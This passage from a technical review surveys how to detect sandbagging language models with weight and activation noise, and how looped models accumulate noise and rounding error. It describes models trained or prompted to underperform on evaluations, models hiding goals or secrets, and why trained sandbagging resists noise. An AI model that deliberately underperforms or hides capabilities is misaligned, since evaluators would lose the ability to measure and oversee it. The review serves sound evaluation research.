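Training raised both models above their password scores on every one of these tasks, and Oak far above. On the hacking puzzles, the password raises Oak's score by 13 points and the demonstration raised it by 36, so most of the gain did not come from undoing sandbagging as the game defines it.

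Training also raised the scores of honest models. Baobab rose from 55% to 65% on GPQA Diamond, and the unmodified small Llama from 61% to 71% on BIG-Bench Hard. Baobab's score at tic-tac-toe went from 28% to 98%, because the opponent always plays the same way and a model can win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. Training, like noise, therefore does not easily separate sandbagging from benign under-elicitation. The researchers recommend it mainly for removing either kind of underperformance before an evaluation.

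It also works only if the demonstration resembles the situation in which the model sandbags. Training Oak on other tasks did not raise its hacking score. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B to fail maths problems only when the prompt contains a marker announcing an external audit. They then trained it on 50 correct solutions without the marker. This did not restore the ability, and the score on marked problems fell from 4% to 1%. An auditor can avoid this mismatch by training on prompts taken unchanged from the evaluation, but only if somebody can supply correct answers to them.

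Weight-noise tests require a way to grade the model's work, but no demonstrations. This is an advantage for tasks such as open-ended research, where people may be unable to write demonstrations. However, repeating the evaluation at every noise setting takes a lot of compute when each task requires many steps.

### Other models trained to sandbag

Cedar and Oak are only two models, and both come from the same original. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) password-locked eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning closed 90 to 103% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores, while weight noise closed 0 to 3%.

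Noise closed none of the gap, which casts doubt on how strong the noise was. The gap is 98 points, so the locked Qwen2.5-32B can score at most 2%. The researchers took the option the model rated highest as its answer. If noise had scrambled those ratings completely, the model would have got about a quarter of the four-option questions right by luck, which would have closed about a quarter of the gap. Instead, the model must have kept avoiding the right answers. The comparison is good evidence that mild noise does not open these locks, but little evidence about a full sweep up to strong noise.

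Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, added ordinary noise to all the weights of both prompted and trained sandbaggers. They chose the noise strength using 400 separate questions and reported the average of five trials, which is stricter than taking the best score from a sweep of noise strengths.

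Noise raised the average score of models prompted to sandbag in 10 of 12 combinations of four models and three benchmarks. Qwen3-32B went from 27% to 56% on MMLU. Results varied widely between trials, however. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 41% on MMLU, with a spread of ± 19 points. Some of the gains may also reflect guessing rather than recovered knowledge. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, Llama's average rose from 14.5% to 24.7%, which is about what random guessing among four options would give.

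The trained sandbaggers were two password-locked versions of Mistral and two that other researchers had also put through circuit breaking. With noise, the password-locked versions scored about 16%. When given the first words of the answer, one scored 57% and the other 50%, so they had the ability and noise did not bring it out. The circuit-broken versions scored practically zero under noise, as the earlier reasoning about their whole-vector changes would suggest.

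### Noise in activations

Several other experiments disturbed a model's activations instead of its weights. They are only indirect evidence about the weight-noise test, but they show a similar contrast between prompted and trained behaviour.

Le and colleagues cite Fabien Roger's work for its small gains on written-out maths. Roger added random vectors to the activations at a single layer. In one experiment, he told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer like a small child who is bad at counting. Noise clearly improved its arithmetic when it had to answer at once, but helped only moderately when it could reason step by step. He then gave 32 competition maths problems to a password-locked model. Noise did not help when the model always chose its most likely next token, and even the best of 100 noise vectors produced only a small gain when it chose tokens partly at random. Roger also tried to amplify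 the rare successes by training the model on them, but this failed.

The sandbagging game followed an earlier one, in which auditors looked for a goal hidden in a model. They added the same random vector to every token's activations in a middle layer and asked the model to explain its odd behaviour. The model revealed the goal in about 0.7% of its answers, compared with 0.1 to 0.2% without noise. Despite this roughly fivefold increase, an auditor would still have to read about 140 answers to find one disclosure and recognise it among the false statements that noise also produces.

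*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports a similar failure with three models trained to keep secrets. The researchers tried many layers and noise strengths and picked the best setting for each model, but an auditor given the resulting answers did not do significantly better than without them.

Using noise to recover a secret is also harder than using it to recover a multiple-choice score. The score rises if noise changes a single answer to the correct letter, but to disclose a secret the model must write a coherent sentence about something it has learned not to discuss.

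### Why trained sandbagging resists noise

The most plausible explanation is that prompting produces more fragile underperformance than training does. In the small replication on Qwen2.5-1.5B described earlier, slight changes in the prompt's wording could determine whether the model sandbagged. The model also responded erratically to noise. Some noise patterns lowered the sandbagging model's score when they were weak but raised it when the author scaled them up.

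Le and colleagues found a difference inside the models that fits this explanation, using a sandbagging axis like the one in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*. In their prompted sandbaggers, the honest value on this axis was close to zero, so erasing the signal was often enough to restore the ability. In many password-locked models, the honest value was far from zero, and random noise is better suited to erasing a signal than to producing a particular value. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, had a value of −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked, and its score jumped at around +31. Setting the value to zero closed 34% of the gap in this model and only 6% in Qwen2.5-32B.

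By a rough calculation, a random push to the internal state of Qwen2.5-1.5B would have to be about 2,300 units long to reach such a value. The state has 1,536 numbers, so typically only about 1/39 of a random push's length lies along any one direction, and moving the value from −28 to +31 takes 59 units. Half of all pushes that long would move the value the wrong way, and any of them would also disturb the rest of the state, including any information about the answer. Noise in the weights does not spread its effects so evenly, so the true figure could be quite different.

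This cannot be the whole explanation, though. In Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-27B, setting the value to zero opened the lock almost completely, yet noise closed no more than 1% of the gap. Either the noise was too weak, or random damage does not remove a signal as cleanly as setting the value to zero. Le and colleagues also found that prompted, fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained sandbagging used largely unrelated directions, so there is little reason to expect that a method that works against one kind will work against the others.

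Imitation probably contributed to the test's failure on Cedar and Oak. Cedar learned to match the small Llama's next-token probabilities. A model that avoids right answers must first work them out, but Cedar may be able to imitate the small Llama without computing them. In that case, disrupting the imitation would not necessarily reveal the right answers.

Imitation also limits how high the ratio can go, because the small Llama is a reasonably good model. Full recovery on the five tasks in the table would give an average ratio of 1.48, well short of the 2 that prompted sandbaggers reached. This limit explains some of the contrast with prompted models, but if the researchers' average of 1.094 covers roughly the same tasks, noise also achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain.

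Low-rank noise is a weaker explanation for the failure. Before testing Cedar and Oak, the researchers confirmed that it reproduced the large gains in prompted sandbaggers. Niyigaba and colleagues added noise to every weight and still recovered little from trained sandbaggers. The sweep may have been too coarse for trained models, but needing a finer sweep would also be a difference between trained and prompted models.

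None of this explains why the two password-locked models that Tice and colleagues tested responded to noise about as well as the models they prompted to sandbag. Perhaps those locks were shallower. Researchers could check this by password-locking copies of one model with different amounts of training and running the same noise sweep on each.

### Sandbagging that nobody trained directly

Defenders of the test can reply that all these failures involve models that researchers trained directly to underperform. A model that came to sandbag without such training might have to recognise the evaluation, decide that a low score serves its goals, choose which questions to fail and make its mistakes look natural. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* acknowledges that its models skip this reasoning and may have no concept of themselves as underperforming.

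One of the auditors in the hidden-goal game compared noise to alcohol, which leaves people their reflexes but takes away much of their ability to plan. The model in that game was trained specifically not to reveal its goal, so its silence may have been more like a reflex than a plan. If so, noise could fail on models trained to hide something and still work on a model that reasons its way to a low score.

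The best evidence for this reply is Mistral Large, which underperformed without being told to and improved under noise, although its low score may not have been deliberate. There are also reasons to expect the opposite. A model with a real motive to sandbag might adapt when testers try to bring out its abilities. If sandbagging helped a model throughout a long training period, the behavior could also become as fixed as a password lock, even if it began as a plan.

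The question matters particularly for latent-reasoning models. The red team trained its sandbaggers directly because future systems may not need a chain of thought to decide when and how to underperform. A looped model could make that decision reflexively on its first pass, or reach it over several passes without producing any text. In the second case, noise would have more chances to disrupt the decision, but the repeated passes could also carry the noise into the answer.

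## What a loop does to noise in its state

Noise can grow or fade in a looped model because each pass works on the result of the previous one. The simplest case adds noise only to the state, the vector that the loop updates. The weight-noise test instead alters the weights, which affects every pass. The resulting error in the state carries into the next pass, and from then on the same mathematics applies as for noise added directly to the state.

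### How far a difference can grow

One pass of the loop is

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*h*ₜ, *e*),

where, as before, *h*ₜ is the state after *t* passes and *e* is the prompt vector, which a carry loop uses only to set its starting state. Suppose a tester runs the loop twice on the same prompt, once normally and once with noise in the starting state, and *d*ₜ is the distance between the two states after *t* passes. The Lipschitz constant *L* is the largest factor by which a single pass can stretch the distance between any two states. Then *d*₁ ≤ *L* · *d*₀ and *d*₂ ≤ *L* · *d*₁ ≤ *L*² · *d*₀, and after *K* passes the distance is at most *L*^*K* times what it was at the start.

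The table gives this limit for three made-up values of *L*, at the number of passes that Ouro, Parcae and Huginn each typically ran in training.

| Passes | *L* = 0.8 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (Ouro) | 0.41 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 8 (Parcae) | 0.17 | 1 | 4.3 |
| 32 (Huginn) | 0.0008 | 1 | 342 |

These are worst cases. Noise would grow 342 times only if it pointed in the most sensitive direction on all 32 passes, which random noise rarely does. For example, if each pass doubles one number in a state of 2,048 and halves the others, *L* is 2 and noise can grow at most 256 times in eight passes. Random noise puts only about 1/45 of its length on the number that doubles. After four passes, it shrinks to about a third of its original size, so a tester who stopped there would conclude that the loop suppresses noise. After eight, it grows to 5.7 times its original size.

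### Contraction and the prompt

If *L* is below 1, the update is a contraction, and any two states move closer together on every pass. The toy re-read loop described earlier, which averages its state with a prompt of 8, is an example. The runs that started at 0 and 20 were 10 apart after one pass, 5 after two and 2.5 after three. Repeating a contraction always leads to the same fixed point, a state that the loop leaves unchanged. In the toy loop that point is 8, and with a prompt of 6 it would be 6.

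Huginn also comes close to a fixed point. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports how much Huginn's attention keys, the vectors it uses to look up earlier tokens, change from one pass to the next. The relative change fell steadily from 0.54 to 0.014. These shrinking changes do not prove that Huginn's update is a contraction, because runs from different starting states could settle in different places.

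A carry loop cannot rely on contraction to remove noise, because contraction also removes the effect of the prompt. Noise and a change of prompt are both differences in the loop's starting state. The toy carry loop, for example, halves its state on each pass, so the state approaches 0 whether the prompt sets it to 8 or to 6.

Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, proves a related result for carry loops that are not contractions everywhere. For almost all settings of the weights, their fixed points are isolated, so a loop that runs until it settles can only sort prompts into a predetermined set of fixed points. Near a stable fixed point, the effect of a small change in the prompt also shrinks exponentially with the number of passes. Re-read loops do not have this limit because the prompt helps determine the fixed point.

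Labovich's theorems describe loops that run until they settle, but Ouro normally stops after four passes. Even with *L* = 0.8, up to 41% of the difference between two prompts could remain by then. A carry loop can also shrink some directions and preserve others, so it may tolerate noise in directions it does not use to store the prompt.

### Parcae's constraint and what it leaves open

The developers of Parcae limited the growth of the state through *A*, the part of the update that retains the old state. Prairie and colleagues let *A* multiply each number in the state by its own retained fraction, without mixing the numbers, and compute that fraction as

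*a* = exp(−Δ · exp(λ)),

where training adjusts λ and the positive step size Δ. Since exp(λ) is always positive, *a* always lies between 0 and 1. With Δ = 1, for example, λ = 0 gives a retained fraction of 0.37 and λ = −2 gives 0.87.

Earlier re-read loops had no such limit. Some added the prompt to the state, which amounts to a retained fraction of exactly 1. Others, including Huginn, multiplied the state by an unrestricted matrix. When Prairie and colleagues trained a model of this kind at several learning rates, the runs that failed had learned a matrix with a spectral radius of 1 or more. The spectral radius is the long-run factor by which a vector grows or shrinks per pass when it is repeatedly multiplied by the matrix. At a radius of 1.05, an error would grow to 4.8 times its original size over 32 passes. Parcae trained successfully at all five learning rates in their comparison, while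 a version without the constraint or extra normalisation did so only at the lowest.

The constraint does not cover *R*, the transformer layers. If a pass retains half of an error through *A* and *R* adds another 80% of the original error, the error grows to 1.3 times its size even though *a* is 0.5. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, studied this gap in very small variants of Parcae, where the constraint guarantees that the state stays bounded and that a fixed point exists, but not that the loop reaches it. Of ten models with random weights, one or two had not settled after 20,000 passes, depending on the retained fraction.

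Even a loop that settles can amplify noise first. Buehlmaier illustrates this with a state of two numbers. Each pass keeps 90% of both and adds five times the second number to the first. An error of 1 in the second number becomes an error of 5 in the first after one pass and 9 after two. It peaks at about 19 after nine or ten passes, is still about 6 after 32, and does not fall below 1 until the 55th pass. The spectral radius is 0.9, so the error must eventually disappear, but a model that answers after eight passes would answer when the error is near its peak.

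In Buehlmaier's random-weight models, too, small errors could grow at first but eventually shrank. With a retained fraction of 0.3, the largest stretch in a single pass near the fixed point averaged 1.88, while the spectral radius averaged 0.84. When Buehlmaier made one model unusually sensitive by shrinking its state and prompt vector, errors grew by up to 147 times over eight passes, but every disturbed run still returned to its original fixed point. A trained model gave correct answers on its eighth pass, when small errors could still grow, and lost them by the time it settled, so its eventual stability would not have protected those answers from noise.

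Developers can also encourage stability through training. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) penalises a large spectral radius and tests this on Ouro-1.4B. The penalty targets the long-run growth rate, so noise can still grow within Ouro's usual four passes. Stability also does not guarantee a correct answer. In the paper's tests on four-digit addition, normalising the whole state after each update kept it bounded, but it settled where the model got the sums wrong.

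### Noise at the start of eight looped models

Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise to the starting state of eight looped models and compared the answers with and without it. They scaled the noise to the length of the state vector, so at strength 2 the noise vector is twice as long as the state vector. They used 100 prompts from each of seven sets, including harmful requests, trivia and MMLU questions. For each prompt, they generated one answer without noise and three at each noise level. The models always output their most likely next token, so the differences came from the noise and not from random sampling.

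The table shows results for four of the models on harmful and other safety-related prompts. Broken answers are mostly repetition or strings of symbols.

| Model | Noise | Broken | Fluent and on topic | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B (carry) | none | 2% | 75% | 73% |
| | 2 times the state | 29% | 51% | 25% |
| | 4 times | 76% | 1% | almost none |
| Ouro-2.6B (carry) | none | 3% | 79% | 66% |
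| | 2 times | 6% | 70% | 57% |
| | 4 times | 88% | 0% | 1% |
| Huginn (re-read) | none | 10% | 63% | 7% |
| | 50 times | 10% | 63% | 7% |
| Parcae (re-read) | none | 52% | 35% | 1% |
| | 50 times | 59% | 29% | 1% |

All the carry loops collapsed when the noise was four times the size of the state. Some wrote gibberish, and others wrote fluently about mathematics or Python when the prompt had mentioned neither. Olszowiec and colleagues call this prompt amnesia. The re-read loops were largely unaffected even when the noise was 50 times the size of the state. Their wording changed, but the shares of broken answers and refusals stayed about the same.

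However, the noise corrupted the prompt only in Ouro, where the prompt is the starting state. In the re-read loops, it only replaced one random starting state with another, larger one, and the model still received the intact prompt on every pass. A fairer comparison would add noise to the prompt vector *e* of the re-read loops. The experiment also did not include an ordinary transformer, so it does not show that carry loops are more fragile than models without loops.

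Amplification by the loop does not seem to explain the collapse either. Olszowiec and colleagues compared the internal states of noisy and clean runs from pass to pass. In LoopUS, the difference grew nine- to tenfold over 20 passes. In Ouro-2.6B it hardly changed, yet both models produced mostly broken text at strength 4. In Huginn it shrank by only 3 to 7% after the first pass, although the model's answers held up. These figures are averages over the answer tokens, so they also include differences that arise once the two answers use different words. This makes them a poor estimate of *L*, but they suggest that where a model keeps its prompt matters more than how much its loop amplifies noise.

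A rough calculation shows why the change comes between strengths 1 and 4. Random noise is nearly perpendicular to the state, so adding noise of strength α makes the vector about √(1 + α²) times as long. Transformer layers usually rescale their input to a standard size, which reduces the prompt signal to 1/√(1 + α²) of its usual strength, or 71% at strength 1, 45% at strength 2 and 24% at strength 4. When asked which town in Virginia is home to the CIA, Ouro-1.4B gave the same correct answer with noise up to strength 1. At strength 2 it still named Langley but added "not in Massachusetts", and at strength 4 its answer was broken.

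Much weaker noise can also change a long answer. With noise a quarter of the state's size, the Ouro models still chose the same first token on 92 to 98% of prompts. After 100 tokens, the noisy and clean answers agreed on only 26 to 48% of tokens, because each changed word became part of the text that the model continued from. This drift would affect a test with written working much more than a test that asks for a single letter.

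### What entry noise could reveal about sandbagging

In this experiment, refusal is the closest behaviour to sandbagging. Developers train it into a model, and it also withholds an answer. In Ouro-1.4B, refusals fell by two thirds at strength 2 while the share of fluent, on-topic answers fell by only a third, which is the kind of gap a sandbagging test needs.

The gap is less useful than it looks. Olszowiec and colleagues read 73 of Ouro-1.4B's on-topic answers at strength 2 in which a refusal seemed to have disappeared:

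| What the answer did | Number |
|---|---|
| Followed the harmful request | 12 |
| Answered a harmless request that the model had misread or invented | 24 |
| Began reasoning about the request but reached no conclusion in the 128 tokens allowed | 25 |
| Played a harmless role that the model had refused without noise | 5 |
| Something else | 7 |

A misread request often differed from the original by a single word. The model could then answer it while still being just as inclined to refuse harmful requests, because the misread version was harmless. The unfinished answers may have ended in refusals that the researchers never saw. They counted refusals by searching the first 400 characters for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and noise raised the share of Ouro-1.4B's answers that started with visible reasoning from 2% to 22%.

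For the two Ouro models trained for reasoning, measured refusal rates rose instead. At noise strength 2, they reached 42% and 82%, because the models often skipped their reasoning and replied with a one-line refusal. Some of that rise probably comes from the same counting rule, which would have missed refusals at the end of a long chain of reasoning in the runs without noise. Only one model therefore showed a large fall in refusals. Ouro-2.6B's rate fell by just nine percentage points, and the other four models refused at most 7% of requests without noise.

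A sandbagging test is also stricter than a count of refusals, because any text without a refusal phrase lowers the refusal rate, but a score rises only if the model answers the actual question correctly. Suppose a carry loop could score 80% but scores 20% by sandbagging, and noise stops the sandbagging on two thirds of the questions. If only 12 in 73 of the answers to those questions address the right question, and 80% of those 12 are correct, the overall score falls to about 15%. If the unfinished answers would also have addressed the right question, the score rises to about 34%, an improvement ratio of 1.7. Noise that stops the sandbagging equally often could therefore produce either a clear signal or none. To tell these cases apart, a tester could ask the noised model to repeat the question before answering it.

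In a re-read loop, an unchanged score under entry noise is almost no evidence for or against sandbagging, because honest and sandbagging models should both show one. If a password or a sign of an evaluation triggers the underperformance, the loop receives that trigger again with the question on every pass, so it can recompute the decision to underperform along with everything else.

Noise added on a later pass might have more effect, because the loop has fewer passes left to remove it. With *L* = 0.8, up to 64% of an error can remain after two more passes, but at most 3% after 16. But late noise might not help reveal the hidden ability, since it could damage the answer as easily as the decision to withhold it.

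Entry noise could still be informative if one prompt led to two stable states, one with the right answer and one with a deliberate mistake. Looking for this by running a re-read model from many random starts would take little compute. Results from Huginn hint at what to expect. In its noisiest runs, it stopped refusing in 14 of 90 cases and started refusing in 15 of the other 1,260. A few prompts seem to lie close to the boundary between refusing and answering, but noise did not consistently push the model towards answering.

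### Noise on every pass

Disturbing every pass is closer to what the weight-noise test does. If each pass adds an error of size *n*, the total after *K* passes is at most *n*(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*^(*K*−1)). A contraction no longer removes the noise altogether, because each pass adds more, but it does limit the total. With *L* = 0.8, the total never exceeds 5*n*, however long the loop runs. With *L* = 1.2, it can reach 16.5*n* after eight passes.

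*Rectified Looped Transformer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) redesigns the loop to limit this build-up. In a standard carry loop, the output of one pass becomes the whole input to the next. The redesigned loop treats each output as a guess at the final state and, on every pass but the last, moves the state part of the way towards it. With *K* passes in total, the state moves 1/*K* of the distance on the first pass, 1/(*K* − 1) of the remaining distance on the second, and so on, until it moves the full remaining distance on the last. For example, if the state starts at 0 and the guess is 8 on each of four passes, the state moves to 2, 4, 6 and then 8.

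Smaller steps also limit how quickly an error in the starting state can grow. If a pass covers a share η of the remaining distance, it keeps 1 − η of the old error and adds at most η*L* times that error, so the error grows by a factor of at most 1 + η(*L* − 1). Over *K* passes, these factors multiply to a limit that rises in proportion to *K*^(*L*−1), compared with *L*^*K* for the standard loop. With *L* = 1.2, the limit is about 1.7 after eight passes and 2.2 after 32, versus 4.3 and 342 for the standard loop. The comparison assumes that both loops have the same *L*, which training does not guarantee.

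To test this, Li and colleagues trained both designs from scratch with 278 million parameters and eight passes. They then added fresh random noise, half as large as the output, to the output of every pass. Cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, rose by 0.61 nats per token in the rectified model and 2.86 in the standard one. Without noise, both models were about as uncertain as if choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. With noise, the equivalent number rose to about 20 for the rectified model and more than 190 for the standard one.

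Much of the rectified model's advantage comes from where the noise was added. Its loop uses only an eighth of its first output, so it takes in only an eighth of the noise. When the researchers added noise after this step, directly to the next input, the rectified model still did better overall, but by a smaller margin.

Altered weights also cause errors in the output of each pass, so the rectified design should dampen those errors too. However, every pass uses the same altered weights, so the errors need not cancel out as fresh noise can. This robustness preserves more of the ability that a sandbagging test is trying to uncover, but it may preserve the underperformance equally well. Li and colleagues measured only how well the models predict ordinary text, so their results cannot show which would survive longer.

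## What happens when the same weight error acts on every pass

The weight-noise test draws its random noise once and uses the same noise for every question. An ordinary transformer applies each noised weight once per token, but a looped model applies the noised weights in its looped block on every pass, so the same error repeats. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, noise added once to the starting state hardly affected the re-read loops, but those loops are not similarly protected against an error that each pass adds again.

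### A loop with a single number

Suppose the state is one number, *h*, and each pass turns it into *ah* + *b*, where *a* scales the old state and *b* comes from the prompt. Suppose also that every pass adds the same error of 0.01. As in the earlier limit for noise on every pass, the errors add up to 0.01 · (1 + *a* + … + *a*^(*K*−1)) after *K* passes. With *a* = 0.9, the state is off by about 0.034 after four passes and never by more than 0.1. With *a* = 1.1, it is off by about 2.0 after 32 passes.

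Fresh noise does less damage than an error that repeats on every pass. If each pass draws a new error with a standard deviation of 0.01, some errors are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. The table compares the two cases, giving the standard deviation for fresh noise.

| Error | *a* = 0.9 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same error, 4 passes | 0.034 | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| Fresh error, 4 passes | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.023 |
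| Same error, 32 passes | 0.097 | 0.32 | 2.0 |
| Fresh error, 32 passes | 0.023 | 0.057 | 0.46 |

A weight error that repeats on every pass does twice as much damage as fresh noise of the same size after four passes, and four to six times as much after 32. Li and colleagues drew fresh noise on every pass when they tested their rectified loop, so their results probably understate the damage from a weight error of the same size.

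After only four passes, it makes little difference whether *a* is 0.9 or 1.1. Inkling 2 Mini runs its looped layers three times and GLM-5.4 twice, so errors have even fewer passes to build up, unless a single pass amplifies them by much more than 10%.

In a real model, the error also depends on the state, because the noised weights multiply the state. If the noise in each weight of a matrix is independent, the correlation between the errors on two passes equals the cosine of the angle between the two input vectors. Weight noise therefore acts like a repeated error once the state has nearly stopped changing, and more like fresh noise while the state's direction is still changing. *DeepLoop* (2026) makes a similar distinction for training updates to shared weights, which add up faster when their effects on different passes are aligned.

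Weight noise can also change *a*. The loop settles where *h* = *ah* + *b*, so its fixed point is *h* = *b*/(1 − *a*). With *a* = 0.9, the fixed point is 10*b*. If noise raises *a* to 0.92, the fixed point moves to 12.5*b*, so a change of about 2% in one weight changes the result by 25%. The same relative change in *b* would change it by only about 2%. If *a* were 0.99, the same noise could raise it to 1.01, and the loop would never settle.

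This effect also takes many passes to show. The loops with *a* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.92 start from 0 and reach 3.44*b* and 3.55*b* after four passes, a difference of 3%.

### Rounding as a stand-in for noise

Most measurements of repeated weight errors come from research on quantization, which saves memory by rounding weights or activations to a few bits. With 4 bits, a weight can take at most 16 values. If these are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2, and the error of 0.03 is the same on every pass, like the noise in the test. The test leaves activations at full precision, so it has no counterpart to activation rounding.

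The size of the error depends on both the number of bits and how many weights share a scale. If a whole weight matrix shares one scale, a single very large weight makes the steps wider for all the others. Separate scales for each output channel, or for each group of 32 weights, allow finer steps.

### Evidence that the shift is bounded

Kolawole, Jim and colleagues (2026), in *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope*, compressed 33 models that apply the same computation repeatedly and ran many of them far beyond their usual depth. They compare a loop to a ball rolling into a bowl. Rounding tilts the bowl, so the ball comes to rest in a slightly different place, but it does come to rest. For a contraction, in which each pass multiplies differences by at most *L* and *L* is below 1, the resting place moves by at most

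δ/(1 − *L*),

where δ is the error that one altered pass makes at the original resting place. In the single-number loop, this is 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1.

Researchers also added Gaussian noise to the weights, as the weight-noise test does, though not to study sandbagging. One of the models they tested was the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has about seven million parameters and solves puzzles by applying a small block repeatedly. Without noise, it solved 71% of a set of hard Sudokus. It solved 65% when the noise's standard deviation was 10% of the weights' standard deviation, 27% at 15%, and 6% at 20%.

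To isolate the effect of repetition, the researchers added noise to the layers' inputs instead of their weights, either reusing one noise sample on every pass or drawing a new one each time. Repeated noise halved TRM's accuracy at a strength of about 0.22, and fresh noise at 0.29. Repetition made the noise more harmful, but by much less than in the single-number loop.

Three puzzle models then ran for 512 steps instead of 16, with repeated weight noise or fresh activation noise at strengths that disturbed the final state about equally. With weak or moderate fresh noise, the models recovered part of their lost accuracy in all 30 draws. With repeated noise, two of the models recovered no accuracy in any of their 15 draws, and the third recovered some in five of 15. In 12 draws with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, another puzzle solver, the gap to the clean model widened by an average of two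 to five percentage points, depending on the noise level. This widening is consistent with a bounded shift, for example because the clean model improves with more steps, but it means the claim that extra passes don't harm a settled model is a little too strong.

The experiments on language models used rounding rather than noise. The table gives the percentage of 100 GSM8K problems that each model solved, so differences of a few points mean little. The last column gives the scores when the researchers rounded the weights to 3 bits for only the first half of the passes.

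| Model | Passes | Unrounded | 8-bit | 4-bit, per channel | 3-bit | 3-bit, then unrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 32 | 42 | 36 | 33 | 3 | 40 |
| Recurrent-OLMo-2 | 32 | 41 | 43 | 35 | 2 | 45 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | 73 | 77 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 4 | 81 | 81 | 78 | 0 | 50 |

Huginn and Recurrent-OLMo-2 lost nearly all of their scores when their weights were rounded to 3 bits, but 16 clean passes, with unrounded weights, restored them. The rounded passes had moved the state to the wrong place, but the clean passes could still correct it. Ouro behaves differently because its state does not settle. Even without rounding, Ouro-1.4B scored about 13 points lower with six passes than with its usual four. Clean final passes restored its score after rounding to 4 bits but not to 3.

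The clearest case of growing error was an image generator that removes noise in deterministic steps. Its rounded version drifted further from the original the more steps it took. Kolawole and colleagues attribute this to the generator never settling.

### Evidence that errors build up

Ingolfsson, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models*, reached a different conclusion from the same kind of puzzle solver. Rounding both weights and activations to 4 bits, with one scale per matrix, reduced the share of Sudokus their TRM solved from 84.1% to 0.0%. Over 16 steps, the rounded model's answer scores moved further away from those of the original. Adding inner cycles, so that the block ran more often, raised the original's share of correct cells from 81% to 94% but lowered the rounded model's from 35% to 25%. On mazes, however, more cycles helped the rounded model too.

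They also trained a version with separate weights for different positions in the inner cycle, so the most heavily used weights each acted 48 times instead of 336. With weights and activations rounded, this version got 54% of cells right, compared with 25% for the version that shared its weights.

The closest comparison to the weight-noise test rounds only the weights. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to 78.5% in the model with shared weights, which kept 93% of its accuracy, and from 69.8% to 68.9% in the model with separate weights, which kept 99%. Reuse did make a fixed weight error more harmful, but the collapse to zero occurred only when activations were rounded too.

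In *LoopQ*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that errors grow in looped language models. In Ouro-1.4B, the relative error in the state rose over the four passes. Plain rounding of weights and activations to 4 bits reduced the model's MMLU score from 69% to 23%, about chance level. With 8-bit activations, it scored 36%.

Here too, rounding activations seems to cause most of the damage. FlatQuant, one of the existing rounding methods that Fang and colleagues tested, gave Ouro-1.4B a perplexity of 6.9 on the LAMBADA benchmark with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, close to the original's 6.2. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model equally uncertain. With the same 4-bit weights and four passes but 4-bit activations, perplexity exceeded 1,000.

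In *LOOPY*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for rounding settings that work well at a model's full number of passes. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks, with 4-bit weights throughout.

| Model | Passes | Unrounded | 8-bit activations | 4-bit activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | 64.7% | 63.0% | 57.8% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 4 | 69.7% | 68.6% | 64.4% |
| Recurrent-Llama | 16 | 38.6% | 37.2% | 32.0% |
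| Huginn | 32 | 50.4% | 49.2% | 37.3% |

With 8-bit activations, Huginn lost no more over 32 passes than Ouro did over four, but with 4-bit activations it lost the most. The number of passes therefore does not predict the loss when errors are small, although it may matter when they are large.

Passes also differ in how sensitive they are to error. *LoopQuant* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) splits the error on each pass into the part that rounding would cause on the original state and the extra part caused by earlier passes having already moved the state. The method gives more activation bits to the passes where rounding hurts the final prediction most. Gaussian weight noise can't be adjusted for each pass in this way, because every pass uses the same weights.

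### What reconciles the two accounts

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Ingolfsson and colleagues use the same bound as Kolawole and colleagues, which limits how far the loop's fixed point moves if the rounded loop is still a contraction. The error can grow for several passes before the loop reaches that fixed point, so if the model stops early, only the growth is visible. Fang and colleagues measured error over four or eight passes, so their curves cannot show whether it would level off later.

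A weight error can ruin a model's answers even when the resulting shift in its state stays limited. In *Quantizing Looped Transformers*, Li (2026) rounded the weights of Recurrent-Llama and tracked its state for 64 passes, twice the usual number. The distance from the original model's state came within 1% of its final value after four passes and stayed there, but with one scale per channel, the model's GSM8K score fell from 50% to 0%. Kolawole and colleagues found a similarly clear case in DEQ-Transformer, a small language model that repeats its computation until it reaches a fixed point. Harsh rounding raised its perplexity from 23 to about 2,400, yet by the usual measure of convergence it settled hundreds of times more precisely than the original.

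Errors build up without limit if the altered loop does not settle, either because the original did not or because the alteration changed the loop's equivalent of *a*. Li found signs of such a change in Huginn. Rounding the layer through which the state enters each pass raised the average local spectral radius, the long-run growth factor for small errors, from 1.06 to 1.15. The radius exceeded 1 on all 30 prompts tested, up from nine before rounding.

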